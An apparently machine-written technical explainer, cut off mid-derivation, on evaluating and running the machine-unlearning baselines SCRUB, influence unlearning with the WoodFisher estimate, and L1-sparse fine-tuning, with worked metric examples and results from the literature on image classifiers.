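# Three approximate unlearning baselines: SCRUB, influence unlearning with WoodFisher, and L1-sparse fine-tuning

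## What unlearning has to achieve and how it is scored

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The best-known motive is privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that an organisation delete their data, but a neural network can retain traces of that data after the files are deleted. People also want to undo the effect of wrong labels, outdated records, or examples that an attacker added to the training set.

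Papers on new unlearning methods often compare them with three older ones: SCRUB, WoodFisher and L1-sparse. These three work in very different ways but share a target, and their scores are hard to interpret without knowing what that target is.

### The network that never saw the data

The original model is the network trained on all the data, before any unlearning. The forget set contains the training examples whose influence must be removed, and the retain set contains the examples that may still be used, normally all the others. The retrained model is a network trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It is the reference for successful unlearning because it was not trained on the forget set and so cannot carry any influence from it.

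Retraining is slow. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) timed retraining a mid-sized image network called ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. It took about 43 minutes, against roughly three for most of the faster methods they tried. Waiting 43 minutes once is acceptable, but the same ratio becomes a problem when the model is large and deletion requests keep coming. Approximate unlearning saves time by changing the original model's weights so that the network behaves like a retrained one, without a guarantee that it does.

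"Behaves like" has a formal version. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), so retraining twice gives two slightly different networks, and the thing to match is a distribution over networks. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, their report on a competition that drew nearly 1,200 teams, write A for the training algorithm, D for the data, S for the forget set and U for the unlearning algorithm. U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible weights,

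Pr[A(D without S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. Small ε and δ mean that nobody can reliably tell an unlearned network from a retrained one. When both are zero the unlearning is exact. For deep networks the only known route to exact unlearning is to retrain everything, or to split the data among several sub-models in advance and retrain the ones that a request affects. If the forget set is spread over all the sub-models, the split saves nothing. For approximate methods ε and δ are generally unknown, which is why the field leans on empirical scores.

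*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SCRUB, relays two objections to using the retrained model as a reference. The first is that training on two data sets with no overlap can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so having weights close to the retrained model's doesn't prove that anything was forgotten. The second is that retraining with different settings produces different networks, so a model can differ from one particular retrained model without having failed to unlearn. Comparing behaviour over several runs, as most papers do, partly weakens the second objection. It helps less with the first, because a network could answer like a retrained one and still hold information that its answers don't reveal.

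### How often should the network miss what it forgot?

Experiments differ in which examples they remove, and this choice greatly affects how the model should behave on the forget set. In class-wise forgetting, the forget set is every training example of one class. In random forgetting, it is a random sample from all classes, often a tenth of the training data.

Suppose we train a network to sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into their ten classes. If we remove every cat from the training data and retrain, the new network never learns to answer "cat", so it gets every cat wrong. Jia and colleagues measured this 100% error for retrained models in class-wise forgetting. If we instead remove a random tenth of all the photographs, the retrained network has still seen thousands of cats and recognises most of the missing ones as it would any new cat. It misclassified 5.41% of the forgotten photographs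 and 5.58% of the test photographs, so it did about as well on the forgotten photographs as on other unseen ones.

So a method that raises the error on a random forget set to 40% has produced a network that no retraining would give, and that network fails unusually often on the photographs somebody wanted removed. The higher error does not mean that the method has forgotten more.

Kurmanji and colleagues also use an intermediate case, which they call selective unlearning, where they remove 100 photographs from one class and leave the rest of that class in the retain set. The network's error on the removed photographs should then be about the same as its error on held-out photographs of that class.

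### The usual scores

The set of scores Jia and colleagues used in 2023 is now close to standard in image classification, though later papers change the details.

Unlearning accuracy (UA) is, despite its name, an error rate, equal to one minus the network's accuracy on the forget set. It should match the retrained model's value and need not be high. Retain accuracy (RA) is accuracy on the retain set, and test accuracy (TA) is accuracy on data outside the training set. "Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning" calls RA "remaining accuracy" and reports run time in minutes. For class-wise forgetting, it leaves the forgotten class out of the test data, since a retrained network would misclassify all of it.

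The remaining score comes from a membership inference attack (MIA), which predicts whether an example was in the training data. The attack relies on the fact that networks tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. The confidence comes from the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the raw class scores z into probabilities that add up to one: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Jia and colleagues train a small predictor on equal numbers of retained and test examples to distinguish seen from unseen data by the network's confidence, then run it on the forget set. MIA-efficacy is the share of forgotten examples that the predictor labels as never trained on.

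The retrained model's MIA-efficacy in random forgetting was 13.12%. That model was never trained on the forgotten photographs, but the attack still classified about 87% of them as training data. Because the attack is weak, an MIA-efficacy score is meaningful only when compared with the retrained model's score.

That holds for all the scores, so papers often boil them down to an average gap to retraining: take the absolute difference between the unlearned and the retrained model on each score, then the mean. *CoUn* (2025) writes it out as

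average gap = ¼ (|RA − RA\*| + |UA − UA\*| + |TA − TA\*| + |MIA − MIA\*|),

where the star marks the retrained model. Here is one worked by hand, from Jia and colleagues' results for their L1-sparse method on CIFAR-10 with a random tenth forgotten (all values in per cent):

| Score | Retrained model | L1-sparse unlearning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA | 5.41 | 5.35 | 0.06 |
| MIA-efficacy | 13.12 | 12.71 | 0.41 |
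| RA | 100.00 | 97.39 | 2.61 |
| TA | 94.42 | 91.26 | 3.16 |

The differences add up to 6.24, and a quarter of that is 1.56. Nearly all of the gap comes from lost accuracy on retained and test data.

An average gap of 1.56 can be judged against what the original model would score without any unlearning. A network that still fits all its training data has a UA near 0, which is about 5.41 from the retrained model's. Its retain and test accuracy should be close to the retrained model's, and its MIA-efficacy should be lower by at most 13.12. These differences add up to 18.53, for an average gap of about 4.6 at worst. In the same experiment, influence unlearning had an average gap of 4.07 and plain gradient ascent 4.26, so neither clearly beats leaving the network alone. In class-wise forgetting, the original model would have a UA of about 0 where 100 is wanted, so its average gap could not be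 below about 25. The average gap therefore separates unlearning from doing nothing much better in class-wise forgetting than in random forgetting, at least on a data set as easy as CIFAR-10.

Papers also define these scores in opposite directions. *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025) and *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) both define UA as accuracy on the forget set, the reverse of Jia and colleagues' usage, so a value of 5 in one paper corresponds to 95 in another. *Improving Unlearning* also counts the forgotten examples that the attack labels as training data, whereas MIA-efficacy counts the ones it labels as unseen. These reversals don't change the average gap, because |(1 − a) − (1 − b)| equals |a − b|, but they do affect statements like "lower is better". Both papers apply that description to their attack scores, and it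 is wrong once a score has dropped below the retrained model's.

The average gap also depends on the attack used. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) keeps the four-part average but uses a stronger attack, which compares the network's confidence in the true label with that of four reference networks trained without the forget set. Its average gap is therefore a different measurement from the one Jia and colleagues report under the same name.

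### Three reasons to forget

Matching the retrained model is the right goal for privacy, but Kurmanji and colleagues argue that it isn't always the goal. They distinguish three aims of unlearning and say that what counts as forgetting depends on the aim.

One goal of unlearning is to remove a bias. The forget set then contains examples whose labels reflect behaviour that the network should never show, so the best outcome is the highest possible error on those examples without harming performance on other data. Matching a model retrained without the forget set would not be enough, because that model may still produce some of those labels by generalising from the rest of the data.

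Another goal is to resolve confusion caused by wrong labels. Kurmanji and colleagues took five classes of CIFAR-10, labelled 50 examples of class 0 as class 1 and 50 of class 1 as class 0, and trained a network on all the data. They then made the mislabelled examples the forget set and measured how often the network still confused the two classes on clean test photographs. On 200 test photographs, the original ResNet confused them 92 times on average, the retrained one about 18 times, and SCRUB about 20 times. Further training on the retain set alone only reduced the number to 79, so a method can preserve accuracy on retained data and still fail to do what the user asked.

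The third aim is privacy, which requires the error on the forget set to be only as high as it would be after retraining. A higher error reveals which examples were removed. If a network classifies most cats correctly but fails badly on a photograph of one ordinary cat, an attacker can guess that somebody asked for that photograph's removal.

For this aim, Kurmanji and colleagues use an attack based on the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Their loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. They train a classifier to distinguish the losses of forgotten examples from those of test examples, then measure its accuracy on losses it has not seen, half from each group. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing and means a perfect defence. This accuracy is on a different scale from MIA-efficacy, although many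 papers label both "MIA".

The selective case supports the warning about too much error. With ResNet on CIFAR-10, the attack reached 54% against the retrained model and about 65% against the untouched original. It reached 78% against SCRUB, which is designed to push the forget error as high as it can, so unlearning made the attack more successful. The result depends on the architecture, since with All-CNN the attack reached only about 54% against SCRUB, compared with 71% against the original. Still, having the highest forget error is relevant to removing biases and is not by itself evidence of better privacy.

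### The simple methods that everyone compares against

Three simple procedures appear in almost every comparison. All of them use the gradient, the list of slopes showing how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Ordinary training lowers the loss by taking small steps against the gradient.

Fine-tuning continues training the original model on the retain set only. It is meant to work through catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old knowledge when they are trained further without it. But the original model already fits the retain set, so there is little pressure on the weights to change. In Jia and colleagues' class-wise experiment on CIFAR-10, ten epochs (full passes through the data) of fine-tuning brought the error on the forgotten class to only 22.53%, compared with 100% for the retrained model. Test accuracy was 94.31%, close to the retrained model's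 94.83%.

Gradient ascent instead uses only the forget set, stepping along the gradient to increase the loss on those examples. In the same experiment, it took only about 20 seconds and raised the error on the forgotten class to 93.08%. But nothing in the procedure preserves what the network learned from other data, and test accuracy fell to 86.64% and retain accuracy to 92.60%. The procedure also has no natural stopping point, since cross-entropy can grow without limit, so the result depends heavily on the step size and on when the user stops.

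NegGrad+ combines the two. Kurmanji and colleagues, who proposed it as a fairer opponent than gradient ascent alone, minimise

β · (average loss on the retain set) − (1 − β) · (average loss on the forget set),

with β between 0 and 1. They set β to 0.95 in their small experiments and 0.9999 in their large ones, and warn that with a small β training quickly blows up. They call it a strong baseline and encourage others to report it. It did less well on mislabelled data, where it left 69 mix-ups between the two classes in the experiment above.

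These methods are still in use. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark of 18 methods, lists fine-tuning and gradient ascent among its classical baselines, and *RULER* (2026) uses fine-tuning, gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB as its main comparison methods.

### Where SCRUB, WoodFisher and L1-sparse come from

SCRUB, proposed by Kurmanji and colleagues in 2023, trains a copy of the original model (the "student") to keep giving the original's answers on retained data and to move away from them on the forget set. It measures the distance between two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for probabilities p and q over the classes is the sum of p_k · log(p_k / q_k). The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. If the original model assigns a photograph probabilities of 90% cat and 10% dog and the student assigns 50% to each, the divergence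 is about 0.37.

Jia and colleagues introduced L1-sparse unlearning, also in 2023. It fine-tunes the model on the retain set with an added penalty that shrinks weights towards zero.

WoodFisher began as a tool for pruning, which means setting many of a network's weights to zero to make it smaller. To choose weights whose removal does little harm, it helps to know the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to compute in full or invert in practice. Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, showed how to estimate the inverse from the gradients of individual training examples, often only a few hundred. They tested it on compressing networks and did not propose an unlearning method, though they mentioned influence functions among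 the other uses for an inverse Hessian.

Influence functions are an older statistical technique for estimating how a fitted model would change if one data point had been absent. Influence unlearning applies that estimate to the whole forget set in a single update of the weights, which requires the inverse Hessian. Jia and colleagues rederived the formula and used the WoodFisher estimate of the inverse Hessian, giving influence unlearning its present form as a baseline for the method they proposed in the same paper, L1-sparse fine-tuning. Later work adopted this version. *Instance-Level Difficulty* (2024), for example, describes influence unlearning as influence functions with the WoodFisher approximation. "WoodFisher" in a table of unlearning results therefore means influence unlearning with that estimate.

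### What data each method reads

The scores don't show which data a method needs, which matters to anyone who has to honour deletion requests. If a method reads the forget set, the organisation must keep that data until unlearning is finished. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, point out that organisations often collect requests and process them in batches, so the data can remain exposed to a breach for months. Fine-tuning avoids this, as does L1-sparse unlearning, which *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) notes uses only the retain set. If the original training data is no longer available, the method has to work without the retain set. Some newer methods, such as *IMU* (2025), can do this, but none of the three baselines can.

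| Method | Reads the forget set | Reads the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | no | yes |
| Fine-tuning | no | yes |
| Gradient ascent | yes | no |
| NegGrad+ | yes | yes |
| SCRUB | yes, without its labels | yes |
| Influence unlearning with WoodFisher | yes | yes |
| L1-sparse unlearning | no | yes |

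## Running SCRUB: a student that disobeys its teacher on the forget set

While SCRUB runs, the original model (the "teacher") stays frozen. Only its copy, the student, changes, and it becomes the unlearned model.

### The objective

For an example x, let q be the teacher's class probabilities and p the student's. The distance between their answers is the KL divergence

d(x) = Σ_k q_k · log(q_k / p_k),

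and Kurmanji and colleagues adjust the student's weights to minimise

α · (average d on the retain set) + γ · (average cross-entropy on the retain set) − (average d on the forget set).

The α term keeps the student's outputs close to the teacher's on retained data. The γ term is the ordinary training loss on the retained labels. The forget term has a minus sign, so minimising the expression pushes the student's outputs away from the teacher's on the forget set.

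Kurmanji and colleagues began with the forget term alone. The error on the forget set rose, as they wanted, but the network also got worse on retained data, so they added the α term. The γ term gave a small but consistent extra protection, though it sometimes lowered the forget error. The retain error stayed low for all the values they tried for α and γ, from 0.1 to 3, so these two weights seem to need less careful tuning than the training schedule.

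### How far the student can go

Suppose a network only distinguishes cats from dogs, and the teacher gives a forgotten photograph 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. The divergence for several possible students is then:

| Student's probability for cat | Student's probability for dog | d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.82 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 7.96 |
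| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.37 |

The divergence has no upper limit. Each time the student's probability for cat falls by another factor of ten, d grows by about 2.07, so lowering that probability further can always improve the objective. But a network retrained without this photograph would still have seen plenty of other cats, and might give the photograph a probability of 0.8 for cat, where d is only 0.04. SCRUB can overshoot this value because the forget term does not favour stopping there.

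In the bottom row of the table, a student that gives cat a probability of 0.999 has, oddly, moved about as far from the teacher as one that gives both animals 0.5. This happens because the forget term ignores the label, so a student also moves away from the teacher by becoming more certain of the teacher's answer. In the experiments, though, the forget error usually rises, and the gradient helps explain why.

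Let z be the student's raw class scores, before the softmax. Then log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j), and since the q_k add up to one, differentiating d gives

∂d/∂z_k = p_k − q_k.

*Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) derives the same formula for distillation, in which the student only imitates the teacher. In the example, the size of this difference can approach 0.9 as the student moves towards "dog", but can't exceed 0.1 as it moves towards "cat", so the push is much stronger in the direction that causes errors. The push also doesn't fade as p_k goes to zero, because the gradient approaches −q_k. This is useful in distillation because a badly wrong student keeps getting corrected, but in SCRUB it means that a student already far from the teacher still gets pushed at nearly full strength.

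### The training schedule

Kurmanji and colleagues found that the loss oscillated when they optimised all three terms together, since an update that moves the student away from the teacher on some photographs can disturb its answers on others. Their remedy is to take turns:

1. Copy the teacher's weights into the student.
2. Train for one epoch on the forget set, increasing d.
3. Train for one epoch on the retain set, decreasing α · d plus γ times the cross-entropy.
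4. Repeat the forget and retain epochs until the forget epochs reach a set number.
5. Finish with retain epochs only, to repair any damage to retained accuracy.

They start the learning rate at 0.0005 and decay it by 0.1 after some number of epochs, and they call this decay crucial for controlling the oscillation. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, worked better in their small experiments, while in the large ones either Adam or plain stochastic gradient descent would do. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, was 0.1 in the small experiments and 0.0005 in the large ones. The paper's table of settings leaves out α and γ, but it gives these batch sizes and epochs:

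| Network and task | Forget batch size | Retain batch size | Forget epochs | Retain epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, one whole class | 512 | 128 | 2 | 3 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10, one whole class | 512 | 256 | 3 | 4 |
| ResNet or All-CNN, CIFAR-10, 100 photographs from one class | 16 | 64 | 5 | 5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-5, selective | 32 | 32 | 10 | 10 |

The batch sizes matter because they set how many forget and retain updates the student gets. With ResNet and one whole class to forget, which means about 4,000 photographs to forget and 36,000 to retain, the settings give 16 forget updates and roughly 850 retain updates. For the 100 photographs, they give 35 forget updates and about 3,100 retain updates. Almost all of the computation therefore goes into the retain set. For the 100 photographs, raising the forget batch size from 16 to 128 without changing anything else cuts the forget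 updates from 35 to five.

Where the two epoch counts are equal, training ends with the retain epoch of the last pair, with no further retain-only epochs. This is slightly at odds with the ablations in the same paper. On CIFAR-5, when there were too few forget epochs, the forget error fell again during the retain epochs. With equal numbers of forget and retain epochs and a longer run, Kurmanji and colleagues found no point at which the forget error was high and the other errors were low. They stop when the forget error has increased without harming the retain error, which in practice means watching both curves and choosing the epoch counts for each task.

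On CIFAR-10, SCRUB ran between five and eight times faster than retraining. It remained unstable, which its inventors list among its limitations. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) had to lower the learning rate to 0.0025 to keep SCRUB stable on their networks. They ran 1,000 updates and used forget updates only in the first 200.

### What starts the movement

The student begins the first forget epoch as an exact copy of the teacher, so p equals q for every photograph and every p_k − q_k in the gradient formula is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is a weighted sum of these differences, so it is also zero at the point where SCRUB has to start its ascent.

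Something other than the forget updates has to make the student differ from the teacher first. After that, the forget updates enlarge the difference, because they raise the class scores that are already higher than the teacher's and lower the ones that are already lower.

Weight decay is one candidate, since it changes the weights even when the gradient is zero. Batch normalisation is another. It rescales the signals inside a network using averages from the current batch during training and stored averages during evaluation, so a student in training mode and a teacher in evaluation mode give slightly different outputs even with identical weights. Both networks that Kurmanji and colleagues used have batch normalisation layers.

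Rounding error alone can move a student away from an identical teacher. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports an experiment in which students started as exact copies of their teachers and the KL divergence was the only loss. With the standard loss functions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the student's weights changed in all 2,160 runs. With a version that computes the divergence directly from the raw scores, no weights changed in any of the 720 runs. At ordinary 32-bit precision the false gradient was only about 0.00000005 in size, and the tests used at least 1,024 classes, while CIFAR-10 has ten. The runs also minimised the divergence, whereas SCRUB's forget epochs increase it and so would amplify such an error.

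If none of this changes the student's weights, the first retain epoch will, because the cross-entropy on retained data is small but rarely exactly zero, so the order of the epochs can matter. The pseudocode by Kurmanji and colleagues begins with a forget epoch. The version in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) begins with a retain epoch, so its student has already changed when forgetting starts. A forget error that barely changes in the first forget epoch is not necessarily a bug.

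### Mislabelled data and the "bad teacher"

SCRUB pushes the forget error as high as possible, which suits data with wrong labels. In the test with two confused classes, Kurmanji and colleagues used CIFAR-5, which has only 100 training photographs per class, so the 50 mislabelled photographs in each confused class made up half of it.

One of the rival methods in that test was the "bad teacher" of Chundawat and colleagues. On retained data, the student copies one teacher, the original model, much as in SCRUB. On the forget set, it copies a second teacher, an untrained network with random weights. A variant in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) uses a fixed smaller model that may not have memorised the data.

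Moving towards a bad teacher has two advantages over moving away from a good one. The distance to the bad teacher has a minimum of zero, so training has a stopping point, and the gradient isn't zero at the start. The drawback is that the bad teacher, a network with random weights, gives more or less arbitrary answers, and a retrained network usually wouldn't.

The share of test photographs from the two confused classes that each network misclassified, averaged over three runs, was (in per cent):

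| Method | ResNet | All-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.0 | 49.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 52.0 | 43.7 |
| NegGrad+ | 47.5 | 42.3 |
| Bad teacher | 47.3 | 39.3 |
| SCRUB | 19.0 | 26.0 |
| Retrained model | 24.0 | 19.0 |

SCRUB's lead over retraining on ResNet is weak evidence that it works better, because the standard deviation of its result was 3.9 points and the order is reversed on All-CNN. The two were closer in a larger test with 2,000 mislabelled photographs in each of two CIFAR-10 classes, where ResNet's error was 31.2% before unlearning, 15.1% after SCRUB and 14.8% after retraining. The gap between SCRUB and the other fast methods on CIFAR-5 is much too large to be due to chance.

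On ResNet, the bad teacher cut mix-ups between classes 0 and 1 from 92 to 27 on 200 test photographs, not far from SCRUB's 20. But its error rate of 47.3% is about 95 photographs, so the student must have started confusing the two classes with the three remaining ones, in about 68 photographs. Goel and colleagues also got poor results from the bad teacher and give the same reason, that random answers on the forget set conflict with the aim of restoring the right ones. However, Kurmanji and colleagues had to write their own version of the method because no public code was available.

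### Rewinding to a less extreme checkpoint

When the goal is privacy, SCRUB's forget error can end up far too high. SCRUB+R estimates the right level from held-out data, because retraining the model to find it would make unlearning unnecessary.

The user first sets aside validation examples distributed like the forget set. If the forget set contains only cats, the validation set does too. SCRUB then runs as usual and saves a checkpoint after every epoch. At the end, the user measures the student's error on the validation set and goes back to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that value. For instance, if the student ends with a 70% error on the forgotten cats and 30% on the validation cats, the user picks the checkpoint where the error on the forgotten cats was about 30%.

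The student never trained on the validation cats, so it can only classify them correctly by generalising from other data. By the end of the run, it has also forgotten as much as it is going to. Its error on the validation cats should then resemble that of a network that never saw the forgotten cats. But if the forget epochs have damaged the student's ability to classify cats in general, the target error will be too high.

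Kurmanji and colleagues tested rewinding with their loss-based membership attack, for which 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. ResNet had to forget 100 CIFAR-10 photographs from one class. The results over three runs were (in per cent):

| Model | Forget error | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| SCRUB | 71.7 | 78.0 |
| SCRUB+R | 19.3 | 58.7 |
| Retrained model | 29.3 | 54.0 |

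Rewinding removed most of the excess and made the attack less successful than it was against the original model. But the forget error after rewinding varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points, so some runs must have ended well away from the retrained model's 29.3%. That isn't surprising, because a run has only five forget and five retain epochs, which leaves few checkpoints to choose from. Saving the student more than once per epoch might help, but it would take more storage.

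With All-CNN, SCRUB hardly overshot. Its forget error was 33.0%, against 26.7% for the retrained model, and the attack was right 51.0% of the time before rewinding and 49.3% after. (The paper's main table lists 54.3% for SCRUB here, which the appendix gives as the figure for forgetting a whole class.) Rewinding wasn't needed for whole classes on CIFAR-10, because the retrained model gets all the forgotten photographs wrong too. It helps most when the forget set is a small part of a class, since the network can recognise many forgotten photographs from similar ones that remain.

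But very small forget sets make the procedure unreliable. In another experiment, Kurmanji and colleagues removed ten photographs of one class from VGG16, a network with almost 138 million weights that they had trained on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Rewinding lowered the forget error from 45% to 40%, while the retrained model's was 19%. The attack's accuracy rose from 56% to 61%. With standard deviations of almost 20 points, this could easily be noise. Each photograph also counts for ten percentage points of error, so the forget error is imprecise. With 20 photographs, the forget error fell from 29% to 23%, close to the retrained model's 19.5%, and the attack's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 49.5%.

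Validation data was also easy to get in these experiments, because every class in CIFAR has spare photographs. Someone who wants to remove one user's family pictures may have no others like them. Random photographs from the same classes would set the target too low if the user's pictures are unusually hard to classify, and too high if they are unusually easy.

Rewinding can only lower the forget error, so if SCRUB finishes with an error that is too low, an earlier checkpoint is unlikely to be better. Kurmanji and colleagues report that this can happen because they tune the method to protect retained and validation accuracy, which sometimes ends the run before the student has forgotten enough. They offer no remedy. A user could add forget epochs and start again, but would need some idea of the right error to know that this was necessary.

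Matching the retrained model's error on the forget set may not be enough to stop the attack. When All-CNN had to forget some of its training photographs of a celebrity's face, it made no errors on them, and the retrained model's error was only 0.3%, so there was no excess error for rewinding to correct. The attack was still right 57.7% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the original model and 52.0% for the retrained one. The attack uses the loss, and a student can classify every forgotten face correctly with losses low enough to suggest that it trained on them.

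SCRUB has no theoretical guarantee, and Kurmanji and colleagues accept that this may rule it out for some uses. Their evidence for privacy comes from the attacks they tried, including an adaptation of the stronger LiRA attack.

### What the two data sets have to look like

SCRUB needs the forget set, the retain set and the teacher's outputs for every photograph in both, so the original model has to stay available during unlearning unless the user computes and stores its outputs beforehand. Using only a sample of the retain set would save time but may be risky. When Kurmanji and colleagues ran the bad-teacher method with 30% of the retain set, as its inventors had done, test errors were high, and they switched to the full set. They didn't report the same comparison for SCRUB.

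The α term trains the student to match the teacher on retained data, so the student also copies the teacher's mistakes there. The teacher was also trained on the forget set, which may affect its outputs on retained data. If a hundred forget-set dogs labelled "cat" have made the teacher slightly too likely to predict "cat", its probabilities on correctly labelled dogs can carry some of the same error, and the α term preserves it. The γ term works against this when the retained labels are correct. Results on mislabelled data suggest that the leftover influence is too small to stop SCRUB from resolving that kind of confusion.

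The forget and retain terms can also compete for the same features. Zhu, Han and colleagues tested this in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (2024) using CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes also form 20 broader groups. The group "people", for example, contains "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman". The researchers trained one ResNet-18 on the classes and another on the groups, then used various methods to make each network forget the images of boys and girls.

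When the network had learned the separate classes, SCRUB worked almost perfectly, with 0% accuracy on boys and girls and 99.98% on the retained data. When the network had learned the groups, retained accuracy fell to 11.25%, compared with 98.58% for the retrained model and 95.02% for simple fine-tuning. This task is harder because the correct label for a boy is now the same as for a man. A network retrained on only babies, men and women still labels 88% of the boys and girls as people. SCRUB trains the network away from the label "people" on the forget set while trying to keep that label on very similar photographs in the retain set.

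The collapse is probably due partly to unsuitable settings, not just to shared features. SCRUB also fell to 12.92% retained accuracy when Zhu and colleagues used it to forget an ordinary CIFAR-10 class, whereas Kurmanji and colleagues had a retain error of about half a per cent on that kind of task, also with a ResNet. Retained accuracy this low is easy to notice, and a user who sees it should change the schedule before drawing conclusions about the method.

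### When the forget set is incomplete

The forget set defines what SCRUB removes. Anything left out of it stays in the retain set, where the α and γ terms protect it. Zhu and colleagues also tried to make the network with separate classes forget all people by putting only boys and girls in the forget set. After SCRUB, accuracy on people was still about 60%, roughly what one would expect if the network had lost two of the five people classes and kept the other three intact.

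This matters most for corrupted data. A company that finds some mislabelled or malicious examples in its training data can rarely be sure it has found them all. Goel and colleagues call repairing a model in this situation corrective unlearning. Retraining is no longer the ideal here, as Newatia and colleagues also point out, because the retrained model still learns from any corrupted data the company missed.

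Goel and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in two ways. For poisoning, they put a small patch of white pixels in the corner of some photographs and changed the labels to class 0, so that the network would learn to predict class 0 whenever the patch appeared. For confusion, they swapped the labels of half the photographs in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the corrupted examples as its forget set and measured whether the network correctly classified affected test photographs.

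No method fixed both poisoning and confusion when 80% or less of the corrupted data was identified. Retraining brought no improvement against poisoning below 80%, even though the poisoned photographs were only 1% of the training data. SCRUB did better than fine-tuning against poisoning and worse against confusion. It worked against poisoning only with certain values of α and when Goel and colleagues had identified most of the poisoned photographs.

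One other method, selective synaptic dampening, removed the poison when only 10% of it had been identified. It shrinks weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set, so it doesn't train on the remaining poison. But it didn't help with the confused classes, and in the poisoning test it lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 photographs by almost nine percentage points.

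SCRUB did have one clear success with an incomplete forget set. Goel and colleagues poisoned PCam, a set of medical images that the network classifies by whether the tissue contains cancer, and SCRUB performed well even when they had identified fewer of the poisoned images. With only two classes, moving away from the wrong answer leads to the right one, as in the cat and dog example above. If there are ten classes, a student that moves away from "class 0" still has nine other possible answers, and the forget term doesn't favour the correct one.

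Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* that the damage from leftover corruption depends on how similar the corrupted examples are to each other. A few poisoned photographs in the retain set are enough to teach the network the patch again, and it will then react to the same patch on any photograph. Random wrong labels have no common pattern to learn, so each one left in the retain set mostly affects only the network's prediction for that example.

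Their experiments covered random wrong labels, confused classes and poisoning, with 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and ten levels of identification from 10% to 100%. They measured the network's accuracy on the corrupted training photographs, judged by their true labels, and its accuracy on clean test data. Their main score is the product of the two, so a method has to repair the corrupted answers without damaging the others. Averaged over all the cases, for a ResNet-9 at half its usual capacity, the results were (in per cent):

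| Method | Accuracy on corrupted photographs | Accuracy on clean test data | Main score (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 |
| SCRUB | 47.1 | 90.7 | 42.7 |
| Retraining | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 |

REM, the method Schoepf and colleagues propose, adds spare neurons to the network, steers the corruption into them during unlearning and then discards them. SCRUB had the best accuracy on clean data but recovered only about a quarter of what REM did on the corrupted photographs. It even did worse than plain gradient ascent, which is usually a weak baseline. Gradient ascent can't relearn the corruption from the retain set because it never uses that set, but it failed badly in some of the cases included in its average.

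The amount of corruption also matters. On Imagenette, a small collection of larger photographs, Schoepf and colleagues corrupted only 100 examples. SCRUB's accuracy on those examples was 67.6%, slightly better than retraining at 65.9% and closer to REM's 76.0%. With so few corrupted examples, the retain epochs had less corruption to bring back.

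## Running influence unlearning with the WoodFisher estimate

Influence unlearning makes a single update, based on an estimate of how the weights would have differed without the forget set, whereas SCRUB trains the network for several epochs. The estimate is exact for a few simple models but approximate for neural networks, and WoodFisher adds a second approximation. The update can therefore point in roughly the right direction but be far too large or too small.

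### Deriving the update

Let θ stand for all the weights of the network, ℓ_i(θ) for the loss on training example i, and N for the number of training examples. Give each example a share w_i of the training loss, so that training minimises

L(w, θ) = Σ_i w_i · ℓ_i(θ).

In ordinary training, every share is 1/N. Forgetting k examples means setting their shares to zero and raising the others to 1/(N − k), so that the shares still add up to one. The retrained model minimises L with these shares.

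At a minimum the gradient is zero. If g_i is the gradient of ℓ_i, then

Σ_i w_i · g_i = 0.

This must stay true as the shares change, so θ has to move along with them. Changing the shares by small amounts Δw_i and the weights by Δθ changes the left-hand side by about Σ_i Δw_i · g_i + H · Δθ, where H is the Hessian of the training loss. Setting this to zero gives

Δθ = −H⁻¹ · Σ_i Δw_i · g_i.

The share of a forgotten example falls by 1/N, and that of a retained example rises by k / (N(N − k)). With these values, the formula becomes

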